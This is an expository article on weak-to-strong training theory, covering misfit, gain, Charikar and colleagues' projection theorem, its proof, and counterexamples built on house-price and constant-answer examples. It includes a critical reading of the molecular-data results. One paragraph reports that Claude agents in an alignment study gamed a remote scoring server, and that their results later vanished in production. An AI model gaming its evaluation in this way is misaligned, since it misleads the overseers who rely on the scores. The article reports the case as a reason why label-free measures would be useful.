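# Student–Supervisor Misfit and Weak-to-Strong Gain: What the Theorems Show

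## Weak-to-strong training and the measurement of misfit

In weak-to-strong training, a more capable model (the student) learns a task from labels produced by a less capable model (the supervisor). The student often becomes more accurate on the task than the supervisor, even though it has only the supervisor's labels to fit. Researchers call this effect weak-to-strong generalization.

Interest in the procedure comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Developers steer language models largely through human judgements of their outputs. This works while people can tell good outputs from bad ones, but it may stop working once a model writes a million lines of code that no reviewer can follow. Researchers can study a similar situation now by having a small model label data for a large one. Since 2024, a group of theorems has related the student's improvement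 to its misfit, the distance between the trained student's outputs and the supervisor's labels. Misfit is appealing largely because it can be measured without knowing the right answers.

### The procedure and its first large test

The standard procedure has three steps.

1. Train the supervisor on examples with true labels.
2. Let the supervisor label fresh inputs that played no part in its own training.
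3. Train the student on those inputs, with the supervisor's outputs as the labels.

The middle step needs fresh inputs because the supervisor must have no access to the true labels of the data it passes on, a requirement that Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) stress in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*. A supervisor that had memorised those labels would pass them to the student, and the student's success would then not be evidence that it can learn from flawed labels.

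Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the founding experiment at OpenAI. They used small pretrained models from the GPT-4 family to supervise larger ones, with training compute spanning seven orders of magnitude across the models. The paper's "GPT-2-level" supervisors are small relatives of GPT-4, not GPT-2 itself. For the language tasks, they split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other for the student. They also trained the large model on true labels to find its ceiling, and reported the performance gap recovered, which is the student's improvement over the supervisor divided by the ceiling's improvement over the supervisor. A score of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it reached the ceiling.

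Across 22 language datasets, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap. Adding a loss term that reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Results were weaker on chess puzzles, where recovery was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could pass 40% when the two models were close in size. They were also weaker on reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person prefers and recovery was roughly 10%.

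The protocol has since become common on open models. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for instance, uses it with at most 20,000 examples per task. The student is Qwen-14B, and the supervisors are Qwen-1.8B and GPT-2 itself.

### Target, misfit and gain

The simplest setting for the theory is regression, where the output is a number. Take the pricing of houses. The target g gives the true price of each house, the supervisor w gives an estimate, and the student s, after training on the supervisor's estimates, gives its own. Write E for the average over houses drawn at random from the market in question. Under squared loss the definitions are:

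- supervisor's error = E[(w − g)²]
- student's error = E[(s − g)²]
- misfit = E[(s − w)²]
- gain = E[(w − g)²] − E[(s − g)²]

Gain is positive when the student is more accurate than the supervisor and negative when it is less accurate. The term misfit comes from *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024), the paper that began this line of theory.

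The formula for misfit does not include the target g, so misfit can be measured by running both models on a sample of inputs and averaging the squared difference between their outputs. The sample should be fresh, because training pulls the student towards the supervisor's labels on the inputs it saw, and the disagreement there tends to be too small. In their synthetic experiments, Charikar and colleagues drew 2,000 new inputs to measure misfit.

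Measuring gain requires true labels, because both of its terms contain g. Experimenters have these labels because they choose tasks with known answers and hide the answers from the student. Burns and colleagues point out that nobody will have them for tasks that humans cannot evaluate. They also acknowledge that they checked students against true labels many times while refining their methods, though they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks.

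Anthropic's 2026 study *Automated Alignment Researchers* shows how much can depend on this check. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning known methods on a pair of small Qwen models and recovered 23% of the gap. A team of Claude agents then recovered 97%. The agents sent their predictions to a remote server, which returned the score. Anthropic reports that the agents found ways to game that score, and that limiting the number of submissions stopped them only when the limit was very tight. According to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results later vanished in production. A measure of success that needed no true labels would be very useful, and misfit is the obvious candidate.

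### An identity for any three functions

Misfit and gain are connected by plain algebra. Start from the supervisor's deviation from the truth and route it through the student:

w − g = (w − s) + (s − g)

Square both sides:

(w − g)² = (w − s)² + (s − g)² + 2(w − s)(s − g)

Now average over inputs and move the student's error to the left. The left side becomes the gain, and the first term on the right is the misfit. Reversing the sign of both factors in the product leaves the product unchanged, which gives

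**gain = misfit + 2·E[(g − s)(s − w)]**

The derivation holds for any three functions with finite average squares. It doesn't depend on the models' training, their size, or which of them is better. Charikar and colleagues use it as a step in their proof.

In the last term, the factor s − w is the change the student made to the supervisor's answer, and g − s is the change still needed to reach the truth. If the two have the same sign, the student moved in the right direction but stopped short. If they have opposite signs, the student overshot or moved in the wrong direction.

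A single house shows the range. Suppose the supervisor's estimate is 300 (in thousands of euros) and the student's is 320. The squared disagreement is 400 whatever the house is worth, but the gain depends entirely on the true price:

| True price g | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain | 2(g − s)(s − w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340 | 1,600 | 400 | 1,200 | 800 |
| 320 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
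| 315 | 225 | 25 | 200 | −200 |
| 310 | 100 | 100 | 0 | −400 |
| 290 | 100 | 900 | −800 | −1,200 |

The student is more accurate than the supervisor whenever the true price is above 310, the midpoint between their estimates. Gain exceeds misfit only if the price is above 320, the student's estimate. Over many houses, the last term averages cases of every kind, and a large misfit may combine useful corrections with new mistakes. A house where the student repeats the supervisor's estimate adds nothing to misfit or gain, however wrong that estimate is.

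Mulgund and Pabbaraju work with Bregman divergences, a family of losses that includes squared distance and the KL divergence used for classification. These losses obey a generalized law of cosines with the same structure as the one for squared loss. The supervisor's error equals the student's error plus the misfit plus a product term, in which a transformation acts on some of the outputs.

Since misfit is observable, everything uncertain about gain sits in the product term, and a theorem that predicts gain from misfit has to be a claim about that term's sign or its size. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, write the common form of these results as

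student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

where ε is a residual that one hopes is small. For squared loss, comparison with the identity shows that this inequality holds exactly when the product term is no lower than −ε. The bound guarantees an improvement only if ε is smaller than the misfit, so its value depends on what one can say about ε. Xu and colleagues complain that earlier theorems leave it largely implicit.

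### What the student can reach

A theorem needs assumptions about the student to establish anything about the product term when g is unobserved. These assumptions rely mainly on four concepts, and house prices can illustrate all four.

The **student class** is the set of functions that the student can reach in training. For example, if the student may only use rules of the form "so much per square metre plus so much per bedroom", its class is the set of all such rules. In Charikar and colleagues' set-up, the student is a large pretrained network whose internal features are frozen, and training adjusts only a final layer on top of them. When that layer is linear, the class consists of all weighted sums of the features.

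A class is **convex** if it contains every weighted average of its members. If one pricing rule charges €3,000 per square metre and €10,000 per bedroom, and another charges €5,000 and €20,000, their equal-weight average charges €4,000 and €15,000, which is a rule of the same form. If a student must price by floor area alone or by bedrooms alone, its class is not convex, because the average of an area rule and a bedroom rule uses both quantities.

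**Realizability** is the assumption that the target belongs to the student class. It holds if houses sell at a fixed rate per square metre plus a fixed amount per bedroom, but fails if buyers also pay for a sea view.

The **projection** of the supervisor is the member of the student class closest to it under the chosen loss. For example, if the supervisor is a valuer and the student class contains only rules that price houses by floor area and bedrooms, the projection is the rule whose prices are closest on average to the valuer's. If the valuer also marks up houses with freshly painted doors, the rule can capture the markup only to the extent that painted doors correlate with floor area or bedrooms. The rest of the markup remains as misfit. With squared loss, unlimited data and perfect optimisation, training the student on the supervisor's labels yields exactly this projection.

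This account describes a student with a restricted class better than it describes the original experiment. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks, and they remark that with unlimited data such a student should imitate its supervisor perfectly and gain nothing. In the terms above, if the class contains w, then the projection of w is w itself and misfit is zero. The disagreement they observed must therefore come partly from limited data and short training, which a theorem about exact projections leaves out.

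Charikar and colleagues prove that when convexity, realizability and exact projection all hold, the product term cannot be negative, so gain is at least as large as misfit. Without realizability, the sign is no longer determined. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Each input consists of three independent fair coin flips u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1. The supervisor computes w = 2u + z + v. The student class contains every weighted sum of u and z, which makes it convex, but the student has no access to v. The projection of w onto this class is s = 2u + z, and the misfit is the average of v², which is 1.

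If the target is g = ½u + v, the supervisor was right about v and the student was wrong to drop it. The supervisor's error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, so the gain is −1. If the target is instead g = −½u − v, the supervisor had the sign of v wrong and dropping it helped. The supervisor's error is then 11.25 and the student's is 8.25, so the gain is 3. The inputs, the supervisor, the student and the misfit are identical in both cases. Li and Cai conclude that, in at least one of the two cases, any procedure without true labels must get the sign of the gain wrong at least half the time, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

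For a given supervisor and student, the only missing information is one number, the average of g·(s − w), and a sample of true labels is enough to estimate it directly. In the idealised Gaussian model that Li and Cai analyse, the number of labels needed to determine its sign grows with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the number needed.

One experiment by Charikar and colleagues shows the same ambiguity in trained networks. In their synthetic tests, the supervisor normally used features from a two-layer network and the student used features from an eight-layer network, and the gain roughly equaled the misfit. When they swapped the two networks, the labels were close to the truth, and the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy instead.

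Model size doesn't show which case applies either. When the eight-layer network was again the student but the pretraining data was cut from ten tasks of 2,000 examples to five tasks of 250, the smaller supervisor learned the better features, and misfit again tracked a loss. An observer with only the two models and unlabelled inputs would have computed misfit by the same formula in each of these runs, and so could not have told from it whether the error was the supervisor's or the student's.

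## The projection theorem for squared loss

If the student class is convex and contains the target, and training finds the member of the class closest to the supervisor, then the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit. This is Theorem 1 of Charikar and colleagues' NeurIPS 2024 paper.

### Statement and assumptions

Let w be any function, let g be the target, and let s be the function in the student class that minimises E[(s − w)²]. If the class is convex and g belongs to it, then

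**E[(s − g)²] ≤ E[(w − g)²] − E[(s − w)²]**

The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit or, equivalently, the gain is at least the misfit. The theorem makes four assumptions about the student.

- Its representation is fixed. Training on the supervisor's labels only chooses a function of the frozen features, called a head.
- The set of available heads is convex. The student class is then convex too, because averaging two heads on the same features gives the same outputs as averaging the two complete models. This step would fail if training could also change the features.
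- Training finds the exact minimum of the misfit over the whole distribution of inputs. A student that fits a finite sample, stops early or pays a penalty for large weights need not do so.
- The target is realizable: some available head reproduces it exactly.

The theorem assumes nothing about the supervisor, which may be larger than the student, badly trained or systematically biased. Its errors need not be random or cancel out. The only strength the theorem requires of the student is realizability, meaning that the student's features must be good enough for a simple head to express the task. Charikar and colleagues compare such a student to a multilingual person learning Italian, who can draw on features of Spanish and French that a monolingual person lacks.

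The theorem implies that the supervisor's error is at least the misfit plus the student's error, and therefore at least the misfit. This makes it attractive for supervision without an answer key, because the misfit can be measured without true labels. If the assumptions hold and the measured misfit is 4, the supervisor's error is at least 4. Where true labels do exist, the same inequality can be used to check the assumptions. If the misfit is larger than the supervisor's error, at least one assumption has failed.

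### The proof

The proof starts from the identity that holds for any three functions:

gain = misfit + 2·E[(g − s)(s − w)]

It remains to show that the last term cannot be negative. Take a number t between 0 and 1 and move the student that fraction of the way to the target:

s_t = s + t(g − s)

This new function is a weighted average of s and g. Both belong to the student class, so by convexity s_t belongs to it as well. But s is already the member closest to the supervisor, so s_t cannot be closer:

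E[(s_t − w)²] ≥ E[(s − w)²]

Expanding the left side gives

E[(s − w)²] + 2t·E[(g − s)(s − w)] + t²·E[(g − s)²]

The misfit now appears on both sides and cancels. Dividing what is left by t gives

2·E[(g − s)(s − w)] + t·E[(g − s)²] ≥ 0

This holds however small t is. As t shrinks to zero, the second term vanishes, so the first must be nonnegative. Substituting this into the identity gives gain ≥ misfit.

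The step must be small because moving the whole way, with t = 1, would show only that the target is no closer to the supervisor than the student is. This means misfit cannot exceed the supervisor's error, a weaker result that doesn't establish whether the student has improved at all.

The supervisor, student and target functions form a triangle, with distance measured by the root of the average squared difference. The supervisor lies outside a convex region, the student is the point in that region nearest to the supervisor, and the target is another point in the region. The angle at the student is therefore at least 90 degrees, so the squared distance from supervisor to target is at least the sum of the squared distances from supervisor to student and from student to target.

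Charikar and colleagues call this the Pythagorean theorem for convex sets and cite Elad Hazan's textbook, *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019). The book's version is weaker than the one they need. It states only that projecting a point onto a convex set never takes it farther from any member of the set, which would give a gain of at least zero. The full inequality follows from the book's next theorem, an optimality condition. It states that moving from a function's minimum over a convex set toward any other member of the set cannot initially decrease the function. If the function is squared distance from the supervisor and the other member is the target, this condition is exactly the claim about the product term.

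### A worked example

Suppose there are two equally likely inputs, and the student must give the same answer to both. Its function class is therefore the set of constant functions, which is convex. The supervisor answers 2 on the first input and 6 on the second, and the true answer is 2 on both. Under squared loss, the constant that best fits the supervisor's labels is their mean, so the student answers 4.

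| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target g | 2 | 2 | |
| Supervisor w | 2 | 6 | |
| Student s | 4 | 4 | |
| Supervisor's squared error | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| Student's squared error | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Squared disagreement | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gain | −4 | 12 | 4 |

The average gain equals the misfit, as the theorem allows. On the first input, though, the supervisor was right and training on its labels made the student wrong. The squared disagreement is 4 on both inputs, so its size can't be used to decide which answer to trust. Charikar and colleagues' statement that projection with a realizable target produces misfit only "in the correct direction" is true on average over inputs, so someone choosing between the two models' answers to a particular question cannot rely on it.

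In this example, the supervisor's errors of 0 and +4 consist of a shared overestimate of 2 plus deviations of −2 and +2. Because the student predicts a constant, it copies the overestimate but not the deviations, which become misfit. The copied overestimate accounts for all of the student's squared error of 4.

Now let the true answer be some other constant c. The supervisor's error is (4 − c)² + 4 and the student's is (4 − c)², so the gain is 4 for any c. Realizability removes the ambiguity about the sign of the gain, but misfit still doesn't measure how good the student is. The student is perfect if c is 4, but if c is 14 its error is 100 against the supervisor's 104, with the same gain of 4.

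### When gain equals misfit and when it exceeds it

The equality in the example holds because the constants form a linear class, one that contains every weighted sum of its members, including sums with negative weights. In such a class, the student can move either towards the target or away from it. Neither move can reduce the misfit, so the product term must be zero, and gain equals misfit exactly. The last-layer training that Charikar and colleagues have in mind also uses a linear class, provided the weights can take any value.

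Li and Cai reach the same equality by splitting the supervisor's error into a part within the linear class, which the student copies in full, and a part perpendicular to the class, which the student discards. When the target is realizable, the misfit and the gain both equal the mean square of the discarded part.

A convex class with limits behaves differently. Suppose the student must still answer with a constant, but the constant must lie within a given range. The supervisor is still (2, 6) and the target is still (2, 2).

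| Constants allowed | Student | Misfit | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 to 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| 0 to 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

With the limit at 3, training on the labels moves the student to the upper edge of its range. Without the limit, it would reach 4. The target lies below the edge, so a step towards it would increase the misfit, and the product term adds 2 to the gain. In effect, the limit supplies the true information that the answer is no higher than 3, which the supervisor's labels contradict. With the limit at 2, the student reaches the target, so the product term is zero again and the gain equals the misfit.

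Charikar and colleagues summarise their result as "Gain in accuracy in weak-to-strong generalization ≈ Misfit". The theory supports this approximate equality for a linear class, but for convex classes in general it supports only the claim that the gain is no smaller than the misfit.

### Failures without convexity or exact fitting

Suppose the student can only answer 2 on every input or 10 on every input. The true answer is always 2 and the supervisor always says 7. The supervisor is closer to 10, so training produces a student that answers 10. The student's error is 64 against the supervisor's 25, even though the class contains the target and training found the best fit to the supervisor. The misfit is 9 and the gain is −39. The proof fails at its second step because the class has no members between 10 and 2, so the student cannot take a small step towards the target.

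Exact fitting is also necessary. Li and Cai give a one-number example in which the class contains every number but the learning rule halves whatever label it receives. If the target and the supervisor's label are both 1, the student outputs ½. The misfit is ¼, and the student is less accurate than the supervisor by the same amount. If the target is still 1 but the supervisor's label is 2, the student outputs the correct value, and both misfit and gain are 1.

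Many practical training methods do a milder version of halving. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and gradient descent started from zero and stopped early both leave the student short of the best fit. For such methods, Li and Cai show that the student's error has an extra term, which depends on how the method's bias lines up with the supervisor's errors. Among learning rules that are linear in the labels, only exact projections make this term zero for every target and every supervisor. They warn that omitting the term for ridge regression can reverse the sign of the gain. Applying Theorem 1 to a real model therefore requires knowing how the model was regularised as well as what it could represent.

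Later work relaxes other parts of the theorem. Mulgund and Pabbaraju extend it to classification losses, and Xu and colleagues derive a bound that requires neither convexity nor realizability.

### Theorem 2: approximate targets and finite samples

Charikar and colleagues relax two of the assumptions themselves. In their Theorem 2, the best function in the student class may miss the target by an average squared error of ε, and the student fits n inputs drawn at random and labelled by the supervisor. The class must still be convex, and the student must still find the exact minimum on its sample. The theorem also requires the outputs of all the functions involved to stay within fixed limits. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample,

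**student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + O(√ε) + O((C/n)^¼) + O((log(1/δ)/n)^¼)**

C measures the complexity of the student class, and O(·) omits constant factors. The misfit is measured for the fitted student over the whole distribution.

The term in √ε comes from replacing the target by the closest function the student can reach. Theorem 1 applies to that substitute, and the triangle inequality converts the result back to the true target. Distances obey the triangle inequality and squared distances do not, so a square root appears. With unlimited data, the proof gives an explicit correction:

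2ε + 2√(ε × supervisor's error) + 2√(ε × A)

where A is the average squared distance between the trained student and the best function in its class. Suppose the supervisor's error is 1 and ε is 0.01, so that the best possible student would have a hundredth of the supervisor's error. The first two terms already come to 0.22. Misfit has to exceed that figure before the bound promises any improvement, although the student class is very nearly able to express the target.

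The fourth root arises in two stages. Fitting a sample of n inputs can leave the student's misfit above its minimum by an amount of order 1/√n. By the projection inequality, the average squared distance between the fitted student and the ideal one is then at most of order 1/√n. Turning that distance into a bound on error against the target takes another square root, which gives the fourth root of 1/n. This rate is slow, since halving the sample terms takes sixteen times as many inputs.

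More inputs are easy to add because the supervisor labels them, but they don't change ε, which depends on the features the student learned in pretraining. Measuring ε requires true labels, because its definition includes the target. The unspecified constants also make it hard to use Theorem 2 as a numerical guarantee. The theorem shows that the correction vanishes as the representation improves and the sample grows, but not whether the correction is smaller than the misfit for a given pair of models.

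### Tests on synthetic data

The synthetic experiments use a randomly initialised five-layer network as the true representation. It turns eight input numbers into sixteen features, and each task is a linear function of those features. Charikar and colleagues set up the two models in three ways:

- The student receives the true features, and the supervisor learns its own by pretraining a two-layer network.
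- Both models learn their features by pretraining, the supervisor with two layers and the student with eight.
- Both receive damaged copies of the true network, with random noise added to every weight. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 for the supervisor and 0.01 for the student.

For each set-up, they drew 100 new tasks. They trained the supervisor's last layer on 2,000 correctly labelled inputs and had the supervisor label 2,000 fresh inputs for the student. They then estimated the supervisor's error, the student's error and the misfit on new inputs. Gain and misfit were approximately equal in all three set-ups.

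These plots differ in how much they add to the theorem. When the student has the true features, its class is linear and contains the target, so an exact fit must give equality. The experiment then confirms that 2,000 examples and ordinary gradient descent come close enough to an exact fit. In the other two set-ups, the target lies outside the class and Theorem 2 allows a sizeable departure from equality, so the close match there is new information. Even so, the 100 tasks within each set-up share one pair of feature maps, and the result might not carry over to another pair, since misfit measured a loss of accuracy instead of a gain when the two networks were swapped.

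Charikar and colleagues also tested student classes that are not convex. They repeated the set-up with pretrained features, but passed the output of the linear layer through a fixed nonlinear function (tanh, ReLU or sigmoid). The average of two functions of this form generally does not have that form, so neither theorem applies. Gain still tracked misfit in all three cases.

A possible reason is that the proof uses convexity only to place the first short stretch of the line from student to target inside the class. A smoothly curved class is nearly flat over short distances, so the theorem's inequality can hold approximately if the student ends up close to the target. This reasoning doesn't apply to a class with isolated members, such as that of the student that may answer only 2 or 10. Results from three activation functions on one pair of networks don't show how far the pattern extends.

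### Tests on molecules and text

For real data, Charikar and colleagues predicted physical properties of molecules, such as solubility. The student was MolBERT, a twelve-layer transformer pretrained on molecules for 100 epochs (passes through the data). The supervisors were two-layer transformers with hidden sizes from 8 to 96, pretrained for only two epochs. They then trained a linear layer on top of each model's frozen features. The three datasets, ESOL, FreeSolv and Lipop, each came with three different splits into training, validation and test data.

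They ran similar experiments on text. One used essays by school pupils learning English, scored from 1 to 5 on each of six criteria, including grammar, vocabulary and cohesion. The student was a standard BERT model with 110 million parameters, and the supervisors were miniature BERT models of various sizes. Another used French reviews of public services, scored from 0 to 4, with the 335-million-parameter CamemBERT-large as the student. They report that gain plotted against misfit largely follows the trend from the synthetic experiments.

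They conclude that misfit accurately characterises the gain for the molecular data, but their published results for the same experiments support a more cautious conclusion. For each supervisor, their tables give the student's actual error and the upper limit that Theorem 1 would place on it, which is the supervisor's error minus the misfit. All values in the following table are averages over the three divisions of the data.

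| Supervisor's hidden size | Lipop: limit | Lipop: student's error | ESOL: limit | ESOL: student's error | FreeSolv: limit | FreeSolv: student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.24 | 0.26 | 3.42 | 6.76 | 10.45 |
| 12 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 0.01 | 3.44 | 2.98 | 9.51 |
| 16 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 1.88 | 4.86 | 7.36 |
| 24 | 1.03 | 1.12 | 0.49 | 1.63 | 6.50 | 6.59 |
| 32 | 1.06 | 1.13 | −0.30 | 1.66 | −0.16 | 5.00 |
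| 48 | 0.97 | 1.13 | −0.36 | 1.46 | 3.00 | 4.52 |
| 64 | 1.06 | 1.14 | −0.25 | 1.52 | 2.91 | 3.84 |
| 96 | 0.90 | 1.07 | −0.89 | 1.39 | 1.09 | 4.78 |

In all 24 cases the student's error is above the limit. The difference between the two columns is the misfit minus the gain, so the misfit was larger than the gain every time. It was larger by 0.04 to 0.17 on Lipop, where the student's errors are a little above 1, by at least 1.1 on ESOL, and by 0.09 to 6.5 on FreeSolv.

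Four of the limits on ESOL and one on FreeSolv are negative. In these cases the misfit was larger than the supervisor's error, which Theorem 1 rules out because a squared error cannot be negative. Charikar and colleagues take the negative values as a sign that the error terms of Theorem 2 are not negligible here. The inequality in Theorem 1 is a fair approximation on Lipop but a poor one on ESOL and for most of the FreeSolv supervisors.

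### Choosing among supervisors

Charikar and colleagues built the tables to help a developer who has trained the same student separately on labels from several supervisors and wants to deploy the most accurate version. Theorem 1 suggests choosing the version for which supervisor error minus misfit is smallest. Even if this limit on the student's error is far too low, it can still rank the candidates correctly, provided it is too low by a similar amount for each.

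The rule picks the size-96 supervisor on Lipop and ESOL, which gives the best student on both. On FreeSolv it picks size 32, which gives the fourth-best student, with an error of 5.00, about 30% higher than the 3.84 with size 64. The averages over three data splits are noisy. On FreeSolv the limit for size 32 has a mean of −0.16 and a standard deviation of 1.03. Even on Lipop, the best student's error is 0.049 lower than the runner-up's, a difference about as large as the standard deviation of the best student's error.

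Simply choosing the largest supervisor does at least as well on these data. It also gives the best student on Lipop and ESOL, and on FreeSolv it gives an error of 4.78, slightly lower than the theorem's choice does. Across all the supervisors, the rank correlation between the limit and the student's error, computed from the published averages, is 0.93 on Lipop, 0.64 on ESOL and 0.57 on FreeSolv. Ranking the supervisors from largest to smallest instead gives 0.76, 0.93 and 0.93. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that misfit improves the choice, though size would not help with supervisors of equal size or of quite different kinds.

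The rule also needs true labels, because it uses the supervisor's error. Anyone with the labelled examples used to compute that error can compare the students directly on those examples. The rule saves work only if the supervisor's error is known from another source and the labelled data are unavailable.

Misfit alone does not determine which supervisor is best, even when every assumption of Theorem 1 holds. For example, the student that must answer with a constant could learn from the earlier supervisor, which gives 2 and 6 on the two inputs, or from a second one, which gives 9 and 11. The first supervisor produces a student that answers 4, with a misfit of 4, and the second produces a student that answers 10, with a misfit of 1. Both gains are known without labels, because the class is linear and the target is realizable. But if the truth is 2, the first student is better, with an error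 of 4 against 64, and if the truth is 10, the second is better, with an error of 0 against 36. Li and Cai prove more generally that knowing every gain can still leave the best supervisor undetermined, and that choosing the supervisor with the largest gain can be arbitrarily worse than choosing for the student's accuracy.

Charikar and colleagues suggest two ideas for future work. One is to look for supervisors that produce a large misfit. Since gain is measured relative to the supervisor's own error, a large misfit may only mean that the supervisor was very inaccurate. The other is to combine several supervisors and obtain a gain close to the sum of their misfits. Li and Cai show that when supervisors are combined by averaging their labels, a linear student's gain over the averaged labels never exceeds the largest gain available from a single supervisor.

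Averaging may still be worthwhile. For example, if the true answer is 2, the supervisors (2, 6) and (6, 2) each have an error of 8, and each alone would give the student a misfit of 4 and a gain of 4. Their average, (4, 4), has an error of 4. The student reproduces this average exactly, so misfit and gain are both zero, but the student is as accurate as if it had trained on either supervisor alone.

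## When the student cannot represent the target

Theorem 1 requires the target to belong to the student class. In the earlier example, the supervisor answers 2 and 6 on two equally likely inputs, and the student must give the same answer to both. If the true answers are also 2 and 6, training still produces the student (4, 4) and the misfit is still 4, but the supervisor's error is 0, the student's error is 4, and the gain is −4. Someone with both models and unlimited unlabelled inputs could not distinguish this case from the earlier one, where the true answers were 2 and 2 and the gain was +4.

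Other targets give other gains at the same misfit:

| Target | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | 9 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| (3, 5) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| (2, 6) | 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 |

The student changed the supervisor's labels only by removing the difference between them, which helps if that difference was false and hurts if it was true. With the target (5, 3), the difference had the wrong sign, so removing it produces a gain of twice the misfit.

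### Dropped error and dropped truth

We can make this exact for a linear student class. Any function h is the sum of the Class member closest to it, which is the part inside the class, and a remainder h⊥ outside the class, whose average product with every member of the class is zero. The notation ‖h‖² means the average square E[h²].

A student that fits the labels exactly reproduces the inside part of w and drops w⊥. So s − w = −w⊥, and the misfit is ‖w⊥‖². Now take the identity that holds for any three functions:

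gain = misfit + 2·E[(g − s)(s − w)]

The factor g − s consists of a member of the class plus g⊥. The member contributes nothing to the average product with w⊥, which leaves

gain = ‖w⊥‖² − 2·E[w⊥g⊥]

Completing the square gives

**gain = ‖w⊥ − g⊥‖² − ‖g⊥‖²**

The first term is the supervisor's error outside the class, which the student cannot copy. The second is the part of the truth that the student cannot express, which equals the lowest error any member of the class can reach. The supervisor's error inside the class doesn't appear because the student copies it in full, so it adds the same amount to both models' errors. Li and Cai derive the same result as a special case of their formula for a student's risk.

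Misfit is the average square of w⊥, and w⊥ is the sum of the truth g⊥ and the error w⊥ − g⊥. Measuring misfit doesn't show how much of w⊥ is truth and how much is error. For example, suppose the student prices houses using only floor area and number of bedrooms. In thousands of euros, a house with a sea view sells for 20 more than its size suggests, and a house without one sells for 20 less. The supervisor, a valuer, may also add an amount if the door is freshly painted and subtract the same amount if it isn't, although paint has no effect on the true price. Half the houses have a view and half have fresh paint, and neither depends on the other or on size.

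| Valuer's adjustments | Misfit | Valuer's error outside the class | Truth outside the class | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| view ±20, door ±10 | 500 | 100 | 400 | −300 |
| view ±20, door ±30 | 1,300 | 900 | 400 | 500 |
| door ±10 only | 100 | 500 | 400 | 100 |

The first valuer is mostly right about what the student drops, so the student does worse than the valuer. The second makes a larger mistake about paint, and that mistake outweighs the view. The third overlooks the view, as the student does, so the view adds 400 to both their errors and nothing to the misfit or the gain. The student gains in the case with the smallest misfit and loses in a case where the misfit is five times as large.

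A version of this accounting works for every student, linear or not. Writing the student's error as its departure from the labels plus the supervisor's error gives

gain = 2·E[(w − g)(w − s)] − misfit

Let a be the average product on the right divided by the misfit. Then gain = misfit × (2a − 1), which is positive exactly when a is above ½. Roughly, a is the share of the disagreement that is supervisor error, and computing it requires knowing the target. It is 0.2 for the first valuer, 0.69 for the second and 1 for the third.

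Knowing the supervisor's overall accuracy would not be enough to determine the gain either. Li and Cai prove that, for a given supervisor error and a given best attainable student error, the gain can lie anywhere from the negative of the student error to the supervisor error minus the student error. If the supervisor error is larger, the gain can be positive or negative.

### A misfit large enough to guarantee a gain

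Misfit becomes informative again if something limits the amount of truth the student can have dropped. Let ε be the student's best attainable error, and let g* be the member of the class that attains it. The class need only be convex, but training must still find the exact best fit to the supervisor over the whole distribution. Split the product term of the identity at g*:

E[(g − s)(s − w)] = E[(g* − s)(s − w)] + E[(g − g*)(s − w)]

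The proof of Theorem 1 takes a small step from the student towards another member of the class. Since g* is a member, the same argument shows that the first average on the right is not negative. The second is an average product of two functions whose average squares are ε and the misfit. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it cannot be lower than −√(ε·misfit). Therefore

**gain ≥ misfit − 2√(ε·misfit)**

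When misfit exceeds 4ε, the right side is positive, so the student must be more accurate than its supervisor regardless of how the supervisor's errors are arranged.

The factor of 4 cannot be reduced, as the target (3, 5) shows. The best constant answer is 4, so ε is 1. The misfit is 4, which is four times ε, and the gain is 0. With the target (2, 6), ε is 4 and the bound is 4 − 2√16 = −4, which equals the actual gain.

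The right side also equals (√misfit − √ε)² − ε, so the gain is never below −ε. A student that can almost express the target therefore cannot do much worse than its supervisor. The gain can equal −ε only when misfit equals ε, as it does with a perfect supervisor.

Guaranteeing that gain is close to misfit requires a much larger misfit than guaranteeing that gain is positive. The bound guarantees a gain of half the misfit when misfit is 16ε, 80% at 100ε, and 90% at 400ε. It is still less demanding than the corrections in Charikar and colleagues' Theorem 2. In the earlier illustration with ε of 0.01, the bound guarantees an improvement for any misfit above 0.04, while Theorem 2 required more than 0.22.

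A student can still outperform its supervisor when misfit is below 4ε. In the house example, 4ε is 1,600 and all three valuers produce less misfit than that, yet two of them produce students better than themselves. The bound assumes the worst possible alignment between the part of the target the student's class cannot represent and the student's disagreement with its supervisor. Any part of the target that both models miss increases ε, which makes the condition harder to meet but does not make the student worse relative to its supervisor.

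### Estimating the student's best error

Unlabelled data cannot determine ε, however much of it there is. Li and Cai note that adding any function to the target and subtracting it from the supervisor's error leaves the supervisor's outputs unchanged. If the added function lies outside the student class, ε changes even though everything observable stays the same.

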